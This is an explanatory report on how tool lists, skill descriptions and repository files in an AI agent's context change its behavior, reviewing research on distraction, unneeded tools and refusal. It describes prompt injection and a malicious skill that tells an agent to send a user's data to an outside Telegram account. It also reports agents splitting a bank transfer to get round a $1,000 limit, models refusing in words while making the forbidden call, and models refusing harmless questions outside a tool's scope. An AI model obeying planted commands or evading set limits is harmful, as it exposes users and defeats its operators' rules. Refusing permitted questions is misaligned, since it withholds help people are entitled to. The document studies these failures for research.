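# How text that is only loaded into an AI agent's context changes what the agent does

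## What is in an agent's context, and what it means for text not to be acted on

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model produces text, the software carries out any action specified in it and returns the result, and this repeats until the model gives an answer. Before each step, the model receives a body of text called its context. The user's request is usually a small part of it. The rest describes tools the agent could call, guidance it could open, the project, and the user. The agent may make no visible use of much of this material on a given task, but experimenters have found that its presence can still change how the agent behaves.

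### How a harness assembles the context

A language model on its own has no memory between calls, as Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* notes, so each call has to include everything the model should take into account. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines context as the set of tokens that go into the model when it generates output. Tokens are words or fragments of words, which the model handles as numbers. The harness is the software that puts this text together, runs the tool calls that the model requests, and returns the results. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses for programming work.

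*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex builds the model's prompt. The first prompt begins with a system message, the definitions of the available tools and general instructions. Next come a note on file permissions, any instructions the user has saved in files, and a message giving the working directory and the type of command shell. The user's request comes last. OpenAI's server joins all this into one sequence of tokens, which the model continues. When the model requests a tool call, Codex runs the tool, appends the request and the result to the prompt, and sends everything back, so the old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. A tool definition in the first prompt is therefore still there at the fiftieth step, even if the agent has never called that tool. Each message has a role, such as developer or user, which indicates how much weight it should have,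 but no label marks whether a passage is relevant to the task.

A tool specification consists of a name, a description and a list of arguments. Anthropic's *Define tools* gives the example of get_weather, which has a one-line description, a required location and an optional temperature unit. The Claude API turns such definitions into part of a system prompt, so at this stage a tool that the agent could call is a few more lines of text. Bolin's sample configuration for Codex also includes a weather tool, next to the one for running shell commands, although his sample request is to add an architecture diagram to a README file, which doesn't call for weather data.

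A skill is reusable written guidance, for example on filling in PDF forms, and its two parts enter the context at different times. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent loads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt at startup. The body, which holds the instructions, stays on disk until the model judges the skill relevant and opens the file. Tank and Nama (2026) ran agents on office tasks with and without skills, and they stress in *The Regression Tax* that the description remains in the prompt at every step. An agent with twenty skills therefore has twenty descriptions in its context for the whole task, even if it opens none of the skills.

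A context file has no such split. It describes a repository, the folder that holds a project's code, for a coding agent, and is usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness normally loads the main context file before the work begins. Some harnesses add memory, which consists of notes the agent saved in earlier sessions. The context also includes metadata, such as the date, the operating system, the user's name or job, and the folder the agent works in. File names are metadata too. Anthropic points out that a file named test_utils.py implies one purpose in a folder of tests and another in a folder of core program logic.

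Anthropic's *Explore the context window* gives illustrative token counts for a session in Claude Code. The system prompt takes 4,200 tokens, two context files 2,120, memory 680, skill descriptions 450, information on the environment 280 and the names of external tools 120. By default, Claude Code loads only the names of external tools and fetches a tool's full specification when a task needs it. The user's request, to fix a login bug, takes 45 tokens, or about 0.6% of the context when the work starts. The mix changes between versions. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that Claude Code's system prompt was cut by more than 80% for newer models.

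### A made-up agent

Suppose a small accounting office uses an agent to handle files, and someone types, "Rename the March invoices so that the date comes first." The agent lists the folder, renames eleven files and reports that it has finished.

| In the context at the first step | What the agent does with it |
|---|---|
| System prompt: help the office staff, keep replies short | Follows it in the final message |
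| Tool specifications: list files, open file, rename file, send email, convert currency | Calls the tools for listing and renaming, and no others |
| Skill description: "invoice-check: compares an invoice's total with its line items" | Never opens the body |
| Skill description: "quarter-report: lays out quarterly figures for a client" | Never opens the body |
| Context file: invoices are in folders by month; backups run at night | Uses the first fact to find the files; the second plays no visible part |
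| Memory: this user writes dates as 2026-03-14 | Follows it in the new file names |
| Metadata: the user's job title, the operating system | No visible use |
| The request | Carries it out |

The bodies of the two skills, perhaps forty lines each on rounding and layout, never enter the context at all.

Suppose that in some runs the agent opens and looks through every invoice before renaming anything, although nobody asked it to. The description of the invoice-check skill might have contributed to this, but we can't tell from the trace, the recorded sequence of the agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. The trace shows that the agent opened the invoices and didn't open the skill. To find out whether the description made a difference, someone has to remove it and run the agent again.

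### The presence effect as a difference in probability

One run with the description and one without would not be enough. Outputs vary from run to run even when nothing in the input changes, which is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends several trials of each task. What an experimenter can compare is how often a decision occurs. The presence effect of an item on a decision is the chance that the agent makes the decision with the item in its context, minus the chance that it does so without the item, when the rest of the starting context stays the same and the agent does not invoke the item:

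presence effect = P(decision | context with the item) − P(decision | context without the item)

Suppose the office runs its agent 100 times without the invoice-check description, and the agent looks through the invoices first in 12 runs. With the description in place but the body out of reach, it does so in 30 of 100 runs. The estimated presence effect is 0.30 − 0.12 = +0.18, or 18 percentage points. A real experiment would also need controls for chance and for the added length. The estimate applies only to the runs as a whole, because the agent would presumably have looked through the invoices first in about 12 of the 30 runs anyway, and the traces don't show which ones.

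The body has to be out of reach because otherwise the difference would combine the influence of the description with that of any instructions the agent then opened. Tank and Nama therefore recommend comparing at least three conditions: no skills, descriptions only, and descriptions with bodies that the agent can open. If the office's agent looked through the invoices in 55 runs out of 100 under the last condition, 18 points of the total rise would come from the description's presence and a further 25 from making the body available. Discarding the runs in which the agent opened the skill is a poor substitute for the middle condition, because those are probably also the runs in which the agent leans towards checking. Discarding them would remove some of the behavior under study.

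*Redundant Checks Before Action* (Yin, 2026) measured an effect of this kind. An agent had to open a simulated door. A register in its context already showed which key worked, and the agent could either open the door at once or first call an inspection tool that could only repeat the register. Yin ran 48 layouts of the task with nothing before it, then ran the same 48 after a short exchange in which the user says that penguins are birds and the assistant replies "Understood." The agent inspected a key first in 14 of the 48 runs without the exchange and in none of the 48 runs with it. The presence effect on the decision to inspect is therefore 0/48 − 14/48, or about −0.29.

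The agent opened the door in all 96 runs and used the same key in both runs of each pair, so a test that recorded only success would have missed the change. "Decision" therefore has to cover the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer. The result comes from one model and one family of Chinese prompts, and it depends on the task. In a later version with four doors and a different register, the agent inspected nothing even without the penguin exchange, so adding the exchange could not reduce inspections. An item that has a presence effect in one context may therefore have none in another.

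### Present, opened, followed

An agent can use text in its context to three degrees. Text is *present only* if the harness has loaded it and the trace doesn't show the agent doing anything further with it. The agent has *read or opened* an item if it took a step to load the fuller text, such as the body of a skill. It has *followed or called* the item if it carried out the guidance or ran the tool. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same progression for skills, in which the agent selects a skill from its metadata, loads the instruction file, and then runs any scripts that come with it.

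These degrees describe the trace, not the model's computation. "Read" here means that the agent opened something in a separate step. The model processes every token in its context, including text that is present only, whatever the agent does afterwards. Anthropic notes that in the transformer, the architecture behind current language models, every token can attend to every other.

The degrees are fairly easy to tell apart for tools and skills, because the trace records when the agent opens or calls them. This is harder for context files, which are loaded whole, so the trace doesn't show when the agent reads them. Deciding whether the agent followed them is also partly a matter of judgment. If AGENTS.md recommends running the tests before finishing and the agent runs them, it may have followed the file, or it may have been going to run them anyway.

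Comparisons of an agent with and without some added material often mix degrees of use. In Tank and Nama's experiments, GPT-5.4-mini, running in Codex, opened a skill file on at least 99% of the financial-document tasks and on at most 1% of the spreadsheet tasks. A change in the success rate on the financial tasks could come from the skills' descriptions or from their bodies. On the spreadsheet tasks, almost all of any change would have to come from the descriptions or from chance. So the first thing to establish about any study of added text is which degree of use it tests.

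### Commands and useful information

Prompt injection is the best-known way for stray text to change what an agent does. An attacker plants a command in a web page, an email or other material that the agent will load, and the agent obeys it. Skills can carry harmful commands too. Wu and colleagues describe one named deep-work, whose stated purpose is to record work sessions and chart them. Its instructions also direct the agent to send the report to an outside Telegram account and to collect details of the user's machine. These instructions work because the agent obeys them, and an inspector who reads the skill can find them. A presence effect needs no command, so it can come from text that a security scan for hostile instructions would not flag, such as a remark about penguins.

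Some text should change an agent's decision. The memory note about dates changed the file names in the accounting office, and an agent that ignored it would have done the job badly. The cases of interest are those where the added text gives no reason to decide differently, though the distinction is not always clear. The invoice-check description doesn't tell the agent to check invoices, but an agent, like a new employee, might infer from it that the office worries about invoice errors. Whether that counts as a fault depends on the task. Yin's experiment gave the agent nothing to infer, so it is a cleaner test than most.

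### From arithmetic problems to agents

Much of this research goes back to *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023). The study made many variants of each of 100 school arithmetic word problems by adding one irrelevant sentence. For example, one problem asks for Jessica's age, given Claire's, and the added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago. The researchers checked by hand that the additions didn't change the right answer. When the prompt included an example solved step by step, the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 fell from 95.0% on the original problems to 72.4% on the variants, and it solved every tested variant of only 6% of the problems. In some errors, the model mistakenly used the irrelevant number in its calculation. In others, it repeated the irrelevant sentence without using it in the calculation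 and still got the answer wrong.

Those models are long out of date, so the percentages are only of historical interest. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used synthetic problems to control the distracting material precisely, and found that it affected both the choice of reasoning steps and the arithmetic. Researchers have since turned to agents, where the extra text is often part of the agent's own equipment. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same questions with and without a tool that none of the questions required.

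## Tools that are available but not needed

Tools are the easiest kind of unused text to study, because the trace records every call. In the experiment by Paturi and colleagues, some models lost most of their correct answers when given an unneeded tool, while others lost none. Several studies of harmful requests also report large changes once tools are available, but most of them count the tool calls themselves, so they can't show the effect of an unused tool.

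### Easy questions with a related tool in context

The experiment uses 500 pairs of questions, 50 in each of ten domains, and each domain has one tool. Each pair has a tool question, which needs the tool, and a knowledge question on the same subject, which by design the tool cannot answer. In the weather domain, for example, the tool looks up current conditions. A tool question could be what the weather in Paris is now, and a knowledge question could be which layer of the atmosphere contains most weather. Every knowledge question has a single checkable answer that a model can give from its training.

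Six models worked through four conditions:

- the tool question with the tool available, to check that the model can use it
- the knowledge question with no tool
- the knowledge question with the tool available
- the knowledge question with the tool available, after an exchange in which the model has just used the tool on the tool question

The wording of the knowledge question stayed the same throughout, and the prompt contained no instruction to use or avoid the tool.

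With no tool, the six models together answered 2,945 of 3,000 knowledge questions correctly (98.2%). When the tool was available, the rate fell to an average of 63.5%, with a very wide spread.

| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool available | Trials with a call | Loss that calls cannot explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% | at least 68.2 points |
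| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% | possibly none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% | at least 20.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% | at least 8.2 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% | possibly none |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% | no loss |

A model's general ability doesn't predict how many answers it loses. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the three Gemini models, lost about a third of its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-OSS 20B, a fairly small open-weight model, lost almost none.

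### How much of the loss the calls could explain

A model might fail a question it would otherwise answer correctly because it calls the useless tool and then gets stuck on the result. That would be an effect of using the tool, so the last column of the table shows how much of each loss must have another cause.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered 497 questions correctly without the tool and 117 with it available, a loss of 380 answers, or 76 percentage points. It called the tool in 39 trials, or 7.8%. Even if each of those calls turned a correct answer into a wrong one, at least 341 of the lost answers, or 68.2 points, came from trials where the tool was available but never called.

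The same subtraction gives smaller but still positive figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It is inconclusive for Llama 3.3 70B, which lost 56.8 points but called the tool in 76% of trials, so the trials with calls could account for the whole loss. With the tool available, Llama made 310 errors and called the tool in 380 of 500 trials. All 310 errors could have occurred in trials with a call, in which case the tool did no harm when Llama didn't use it. It is also possible that Llama made an error in all 120 trials without a call, in which case a good part of the loss had nothing to do with calls.

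The tool calls themselves may have caused much of the loss in accuracy. On the tool questions, Llama called the tool every time but gave the right answer in only 35% of trials, so it seems to have had trouble turning a tool's result into an answer. But an unneeded call doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. Grok called the unneeded tool in 80 trials and got every question right.

To separate these influences, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) added the parts of tool use one at a time in *Are Tools All We Need?*, using arithmetic problems that contained distracting text. GPT-4.1-mini solved 90.7% of the problems by plain reasoning, 86.8% when the prompt used the tool-calling format but offered no tool, 48.8% with a dummy tool that did no real work, and 76.6% with a working calculator. So most of the drop came from the calling procedure and little from the prompt format. The dummy-tool result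 still combines the effect of listing a tool with the effect of making useless calls.

### The tool's scope as a limit on what the model may answer

When Flash-Lite failed, it often refused to answer. Without a tool, it correctly named the anemometer as the instrument that measures wind speed. With the weather tool available, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues conclude that the model still has the knowledge but treats the tool's scope as the limit of what it should answer.

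They find some support in the differences between domains. Indefinite integration had the lowest median accuracy, 37% across the six models when the tool was available. The tool in that domain computes definite integrals, a task closely related to the question. Median accuracy was 38% in geography, compared with 90% in civics and 91% in measurement.

The measurement domain does not fit this pattern well, however. Its tool converts units, and one of its knowledge questions asks how many meters are in a kilometer. That question is very close to the tool's function, yet this domain had the best results. The 

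tool could arguably answer the question, which the design was supposed to rule out. Closeness between tool and question may matter, but ten domains with one tool each are too few to establish that.

A common test of tool use would miss this kind of failure. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which every available tool is irrelevant and the model should make no call. Leading models passed 80.2% of the time. A model passes if it explains that the tools don't fit the request, even if it could have answered without them, so Flash-Lite's reply about the anemometer would presumably pass.

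### After an earlier tool call

The fourth condition included an ordinary example of the tool's use, which might correct the models if they misunderstand what the tool is for. Llama's rate on the knowledge questions rose from 38.0% to 65.2%, and Flash-Lite's from 23.4% to 39.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell by 3.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2.4, while GPT-OSS 20B and Grok changed little. Across all six models, the rate rose from 63.5% to 69.5%.

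More individual answers changed than these rates suggest. The models lost 1,056 correct answers when the tool became available, and regained 410 of them after the earlier call. But they also lost another 232 that had stayed correct when the tool became available.

Paturi and colleagues infer that an earlier call reduces suppression in the models that the tool had suppressed most and increases it in those it had suppressed least. Only the first effect is well supported. Each model saw each question once per condition, and some answers would have changed on a second attempt under the same condition. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 64 answers came back and 81 disappeared, a split that chance alone would often produce. The gains for Llama and Flash-Lite are much too large to be due to chance.

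### An instruction that recovers most of the answers

The researchers then repeated the whole experiment after adding to the system prompt that tools are optional and that "their availability does not limit your general knowledge." They also instructed the model to use a tool only when the question requires it, and otherwise to answer directly and not refuse. They describe the whole addition as a one-sentence instruction, but the printed version has four sentences.

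With the instruction, the average rate of correct answers on knowledge questions rose from 63.5% to 88.0%, recovering about 70% of the loss. Llama gained 45.6 points and reached 83.6%. Flash-Lite gained 41.0 points but still answered only 64.4% correctly, far below the 99.4% it scored without a tool. Grok, which had no loss to recover, fell 2.4 points. The gains persisted after an earlier tool call.

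The instruction lowered accuracy on the questions that do need the tool. GPT-OSS 20B called the tool on 94.4% of them before the instruction and on 72.4% afterwards, and its correct answers fell from 84.6% to 79.8%. The unneeded tool had done this model almost no harm, so the instruction had little to fix. Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct answers fell from 95.4% to 86.8%. Paturi and colleagues suggest that the instruction discourages tool use, but that can't explain Pro's drop, because it called the tool as often as before.

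For other models, the instruction helped on the tool questions as well. Llama's share of correct answers on them rose from 35.0% to 87.2%, and Flash-Lite's from 78.8% to 95.8%. Whether the instruction is worth including therefore depends on the model, and finding out requires testing the model on both kinds of question.

The researchers also take the instruction's success as a sign that the models had misread what the tool implied. The result fits that explanation but is weak evidence for it over others, because a direct order to answer and not refuse could help regardless of why the models had not been answering.

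### Limits of the experiment, and newer models

The study reports no confidence intervals, and four of the ten domains repeat some of their questions. The integration domain, for instance, has 43 distinct knowledge questions among its 50. These faults matter for small differences but hardly at all for a fall of 76 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers, and it is also one of the six models tested and in the same family as two others. If it favored that family, it would have raised the Gemini scores both with and without the tool, which would more likely have hidden the loss than created it.

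A more important limitation is that each prompt listed only one tool. An agent often has dozens, and a model given a varied set might be less likely to treat any one tool as defining its task. The tested models are also old by the standards of late 2026.

Zeng and colleagues tested some newer models on school arithmetic. They first ran each model without tools and picked out the problems it solved at least half the time. Then they gave it these easy problems again with an optional tool.

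| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, tool available | Calls per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.3% | 95.0% | 0.10 |
| GLM-4.6 | 95.2% | 90.2% | 0.09 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.0% | 86.5% | 0.86 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.0% | 72.8% | 0.44 |

Three of these four models lost answers, but the subtraction that worked for Flash-Lite doesn't work here because tool calls could account for the losses. GPT-5.2 made one call per ten problems and lost 4.3 points. If each call fell on a different problem, it called a tool on 10% of problems, more than twice the share it lost. GLM-4.6's calls could also account for its loss, and Gemini 3 Pro called a tool on most problems.

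How the problems were chosen also slightly exaggerates the losses. A problem that a model solved partly by luck in the first run counts as easy, so the model would probably score lower in a second run even without a tool. Newer models may therefore still lose some easy answers when a tool is available, but these figures don't link the loss to unused tools. The study doesn't cover the leading models of late 2026.

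### Refusing harmful requests when tools are listed

Safety researchers have asked a related question: does a model that refuses a harmful request in conversation still refuse it when it has the tools to carry it out? Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, approached it in steps, so that they could see at which step refusals start to fall. They ran eight open-weight models on requests from AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents that comes with simulated tools for each task. The request stayed the same while the surrounding text changed in five stages:

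1. **Conversation.** The system prompt says only that the model is a helpful assistant, and the model has to reply in prose.
2. **Agent prompt.** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant whose tools carry out real actions, and tells it to call them where it can. The context contains no tools.
3. **Tools listed.** The context now contains the tools that the harmful task needs and seven general ones, for example for sending email and transferring funds. The system prompt doesn't tell the model to make calls, and the request still asks for an answer in plain English.
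4. **Tools listed, with the agent prompt.** The system prompt again tells the model to make calls, although the request asks for prose.
5. **Order to act.** The request tells the model to carry out the task with the tools.

The refusal rates for five of the eight models were as follows.

| Model | Conversation | Agent prompt | Tools listed | Tools listed, agent prompt | Order to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
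| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |

The agent prompt alone made little difference. In all eight models, refusals began to fall when the tools appeared in the context. Listing the tools without any instruction to call them accounted for 23% to 62% of the total fall, depending on the model. With the agent prompt in place, the share was 35% to 88%.

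This result cannot be read as a large presence effect, although it looks like one, because of how the study counts refusals. According to its appendix, another language model judged whether each reply was a refusal in the first two stages. From the third stage on, a program checked whether the model had called one of the tools for the harmful task, and counted a call as compliance. Llama 3.1 8B's refusal rate of 39.5% therefore implies that it called one of those tools in about 60% of runs, even though the request had told it to answer in prose.

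That result is worrying, but it doesn't show how a tool affects a model that never calls it. If a model saw the tools, ignored them and wrote out harmful instructions in prose, the program would find no call and wouldn't count the run as compliance. Measured compliance here consists entirely of tool calls by definition, whereas calls could explain only a small part of the loss with Flash-Lite.

The counting method also changes at the stage where refusals start to fall, and Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the difference in criteria may contribute to the gap. In plain conversation, their baseline, gpt-oss-20b also refused about 61% of the benign requests, so its 99.8% refusal rate on the harmful ones isn't purely a reaction to harm.

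A smaller experiment suggests that the fall in refusals isn't limited to AgentHarm. It used 250 scenarios in which a user asks the agent to send someone a third person's private details. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these requests in conversation and 0.4% when ordered in the prompt to use the tool. gpt-oss-20b refused 34.0% and 29.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. The experiment didn't test what happens when the tools are listed without an order to use them.

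### The model still recognizes harm but refuses less readily

Refusals might become less frequent because the model no longer detects that a request is harmful. To test this, Rodríguez and colleagues recorded the models' activations, the lists of numbers a model computes as it processes text, just before the first token of each reply. The difference between the average activations for harmful and benign requests gives a direction, and a new request's harm score is the position of its activations along that direction.

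The harm score, based on a direction the researchers derived from conversations alone, still helped distinguish harmful from benign requests when tools were added. In random pairs of one harmful and one benign request, the harmful one scored higher 76% to 91% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% by chance.

The relation between the score and refusal changed. In conversation, the models refused across nearly the whole range of scores. In the tool setting, they mostly went ahead at low scores and refused only above a certain level. The threshold, which Rodríguez and colleagues define as the score at which a model refuses half the time, was higher in the tool setting for all eight models. In five of them, the threshold for conversation was below the score of every harmful request in the set. Refusal rates in the two settings differed most for the requests that looked least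 harmful, by 43 to 98 percentage points.

The tool setting in this comparison includes the order to act, so the higher threshold applies to a model that has both tools and a command to use them. A refusal there again means that the model made no harmful call. Another measurement comes closer to the effect of the tools' presence alone. The researchers derived a second direction from the difference between refusals and compliance, and used it to compare activations at three stages. Most of the shift from conversation to the order to act had already happened once the tools were in context, when the model was still being asked for prose. The activations were measured before the first output token, so no call can have caused the shift. However, a change in the model's internal state doesn't by itself establish that the model would have decided differently without a call.

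The experiments also suggest that the models use partly different neurons to compute harm in the two settings. In the seven models with a standard architecture, overwriting the neurons that contributed most to the harm score in one setting lowered that setting's score more than overwriting the neurons that contributed most in the other. The researchers could not consistently reproduce this split for attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens, and it did not hold for gpt-oss-20b. All these results come from models of 8 to 70 billion parameters, with extended reasoning switched off wherever possible.

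### The tool-affordance and refusal-transfer studies

Two other studies report a gap between what models say and what they do, and both measure it by tool calls. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) used a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting larger sums. An affordance is an action that a setting makes possible. They ran Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B a total of 1,500 times, both as a chatbot without tools and as an agent that could make transfers. In one example, the user asked for a $2,000 transfer, described as an internal correction. The chatbot declined and cited the limit, but the agent made two transfers of $1,000.

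With tools, the share of runs with a violation, meaning an attempted or completed transfer, ranged from 0% for Mistral on plain requests to 85% for Llama on ambiguously worded requests. A chatbot without tools cannot make a transfer, and the paper marks the measure as not applicable in that condition. The reported rise from 0% without tools to 85% with them therefore starts from a baseline that could only be zero.

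The chatbot's text responses are a fairer baseline. The paper's abstract reports that both models complied perfectly in text, but in the results, Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in 18% of runs for two of the five kinds of request. An agent that had the transfer tool would count as compliant whether it used the tool correctly or didn't use it. The experiment establishes that models that state a rule will break it when they can act, but it doesn't test the effect of unused tools.

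In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested how well refusals carry over from chat to tool use. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three: a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. Among harmful requests that a model had refused in chat, the share that led to an unsafe call with tools but no added pressure ranged from 10% for Command R7B to 52% for Qwen3 14B. They checked each call against fixed rules, for example by looking for a request to include protected health data.

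In this study, a run counts as safe if the model calls no tool, whatever it writes. Command R7B's figure is low partly because it called a tool on only 11% of harmful requests, though every one of those calls was unsafe. The prompts also differ, since the chat versions never mention tools and the versions with tools name specific ones to use. Gupta and colleagues say they therefore can't attribute the gap to the tools' availability. Rodríguez and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of availability, because they kept the core request fixed.

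The two studies also measured the models' internal activations in similar ways but drew different conclusions. Both derived a direction from the difference between activations on harmful and benign requests. Gupta and colleagues found that activation along this direction fell in four of five models when tools were available, and they interpret this as a weakened refusal signal. A lower signal did predict unsafe calls in all five models. Rodríguez and colleagues also saw activation along their direction fall for most requests, but the shift was about as large as the typical shift along 400 random directions. A new prompt changes the whole internal state, so a fall along one direction is not enough to show that tools weaken refusal in particular.

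Patching the models to restore the signal along this direction to its chat level eliminated 13% of Llama 3.1 70B's unsafe calls and 90% of Gemma 3 27B's, mostly because the patched model made no call at all. The direction seems to influence whether a model acts more than how safely it acts.

Both lines of work follow *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026), which tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Every model sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden call. The study also scores attempted calls, so it documents the same mismatch in stronger models but doesn't cover tools that the models ignore.

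### Counting the harm done without a call

To learn what unused tools do to refusals, a study has to judge what the model writes when it makes no call. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, did this for seven small open-weight models. Each model received a harmful request and a web address, along with a tool for fetching the page. The researchers added up the harm from both outcomes:

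P(harm) = P(call) × P(harm | call) + P(no call) × P(harm | no call)

Mistral 7B shows why the second term is needed. It called the tool on only 7.8% of harmful requests, but it often wrote a harmful answer without calling the tool, and counting those answers raised its harm rate to 67.2%. Across the seven models, harmful answers without a call added an average of 11.2 percentage points to the harm rate. But the main comparison has no condition without the tool, so it doesn't show whether Mistral would have written the same harmful answers if the tool had been unavailable.

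*MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tests models with and without tools and judges the final answer in each condition. Each request pairs a text with an image, such as a question about how to do what is shown in a photograph of a pickpocket at work. The tools can zoom in on the image, label it, read text in it or run code on it. The rate of failing to refuse was higher with tools for all 11 models in the main comparison, by 2.3 to 12.6 percentage points. It rose from 14.6% to 16.8% for GPT-5.4, from 20.8% to 25.5% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 27.1% to 31.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models are newer than those in the other studies, and the effect is smaller but consistent.

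The researchers then took the requests that a model had refused without tools, and sorted the runs with tools by the number of calls. The models almost never failed to refuse in runs without a call, but failed more often with each further call. This suggests that using the tools causes the failures, rather than their mere availability. What the tools returned seems to matter little. The models failed to refuse 34.2% of the time with a zoom tool that only returned the original image, and 34.0% of the time with a real one.

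But the runs without a tool call are a selected group. A model that recognizes the harm immediately has no reason to zoom in, so these requests are probably the easiest to refuse, and a low failure rate among them doesn't rule out an effect from the unused tools. None of these refusal studies ran the test that would settle the question, which is to put the tools in the context, prevent the model from calling them, and have the same judge assess its answers with and without the tool list.

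## Skill descriptions and repository documentation

If an agent's answers change when it has skills but opens none of them, the skills' descriptions are the only added text that could have caused the change. Tank and Nama looked for such cases in almost 6,000 runs and attributed 84 failures to skills that the agent never opened. Some of these cases are suggestive, but Tank and Nama ran each condition only once, and where the agent almost never opened a skill, its success rate barely changed. Researchers have measured the effects of repository documentation, such as AGENTS.md files, more carefully. It affects costs more than success, apparently because agents follow its instructions.

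### Gains and regressions with three skill libraries

Tank and Nama used two sets of office tasks. One has 94 questions about US Treasury documents, whose numerical answers must be within about 1% of the correct value. The other has 392 spreadsheet problems from an Excel forum. Each of three agents did all 486 tasks four times, once without skills and once with each of three skill libraries, for a total of 5,832 runs.

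After the agents ran the tasks without skills, an analysis step extracted recurring causes of failure from their traces, and three skill-writing programs each turned the same list of causes into a library of skills. For one agent, one program wrote 23 skills and another wrote 7. The agents then repeated the tasks with the skills installed. The skill descriptions were therefore relevant, since the programs wrote them to fix failures on the same tasks.

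A task that an agent failed without skills and solved with them is a gain, and the reverse is a regression. In total there were 553 gains and 324 regressions, so the regressions canceled 59% of the gains. Adding a library fixed about 36% of the tasks the agents had failed and broke about 11% of those they had solved. In a smaller test in *Beyond Gain* (2026), a program retrieved skills for 83 tasks. Gains made up 13% of the paired runs and regressions made up 4%. Only 10% of the pairs had succeeded without skills, so skills broke two in five of those.

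The counts below add up the three libraries for each agent.

| Agent and tasks | Tasks on which it opened a skill | Gains | Regressions | Regressions attributed to unopened skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, Treasury | 73–91% | 45 | 31 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, Treasury | 99–100% | 44 | 37 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, Treasury | 34–45% | 33 | 13 | 9 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 in OpenCode, spreadsheets | 5–14% | 155 | 115 | 45 |
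| GPT-5.4-mini in Codex, spreadsheets | 0–1% | 88 | 73 | 25 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, spreadsheets | 49–81% | 188 | 55 | 0 |

Only the last row has improvements that remain significant after correcting for the study's 18 comparisons. Sonnet opened a skill on roughly half to four fifths of those tasks, so the clearest benefit may well come from the skills' bodies.

### How the study identifies the influence of an unopened skill

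Tank and Nama call the influence of an unopened skill "skill-description osmosis." They attribute a regression to it if the agent opened no skill and either the same task fails in the same way under several libraries or the agent's behavior changed in a way that matches a concept named in a description. If the agent opened no skill and there is no such evidence, they treat the regression as noise and put it in a category called "other," along with cases whose traces they couldn't read.

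By these criteria, osmosis accounts for 14 of the 81 regressions on the Treasury questions and 70 of the 243 on the spreadsheets. In another 59 of the Treasury regressions, the agent opened a skill and its procedure led to the wrong input. For example, one question was about the difference in public-works spending between two years. Without skills, the agent correctly subtracted 407 from 549. With skills, it opened one on finding figures in documents, used 949 instead of 549, and got 542.

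One author assigned all the labels. The second kind of evidence is easy to find because a library written for failures on Treasury questions will mention tables, fiscal years and revised figures, and a wrong answer to a Treasury question will usually involve one of these.

The "other" category is also large, with 95 regressions on the spreadsheet tasks, more than osmosis has. GPT-5.4-mini opened almost no skills on those tasks, so nearly all of its 73 regressions happened without a skill's body in context. Tank and Nama attribute 25 of them to osmosis and 17 to a fault in the grading program, and classify the remaining 31 as "other." So even by their criteria, many tasks went from success to failure with no sign that a description was involved.

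### The customs-duty question

The main example is a question about the average rate of customs duty on dutiable goods in fiscal years 1939 to 1941. The correct answer is 37.7%. Without skills, Sonnet 4.6 answered 37.708%. With each of the three skill libraries, it answered 38.757%, which is about 2.8% too high and counts as wrong, even though it opened no skill in any of these runs.

Tank and Nama argue that three separately written libraries can't have led to the same wrong answer, to three decimal places, by chance. They also note that "revised" recurs in the descriptions of two libraries, one of which also mentions customs, and that the third library contains the phrase "revised figure." They infer that the descriptions pushed the agent towards a revised version of the customs statistic.

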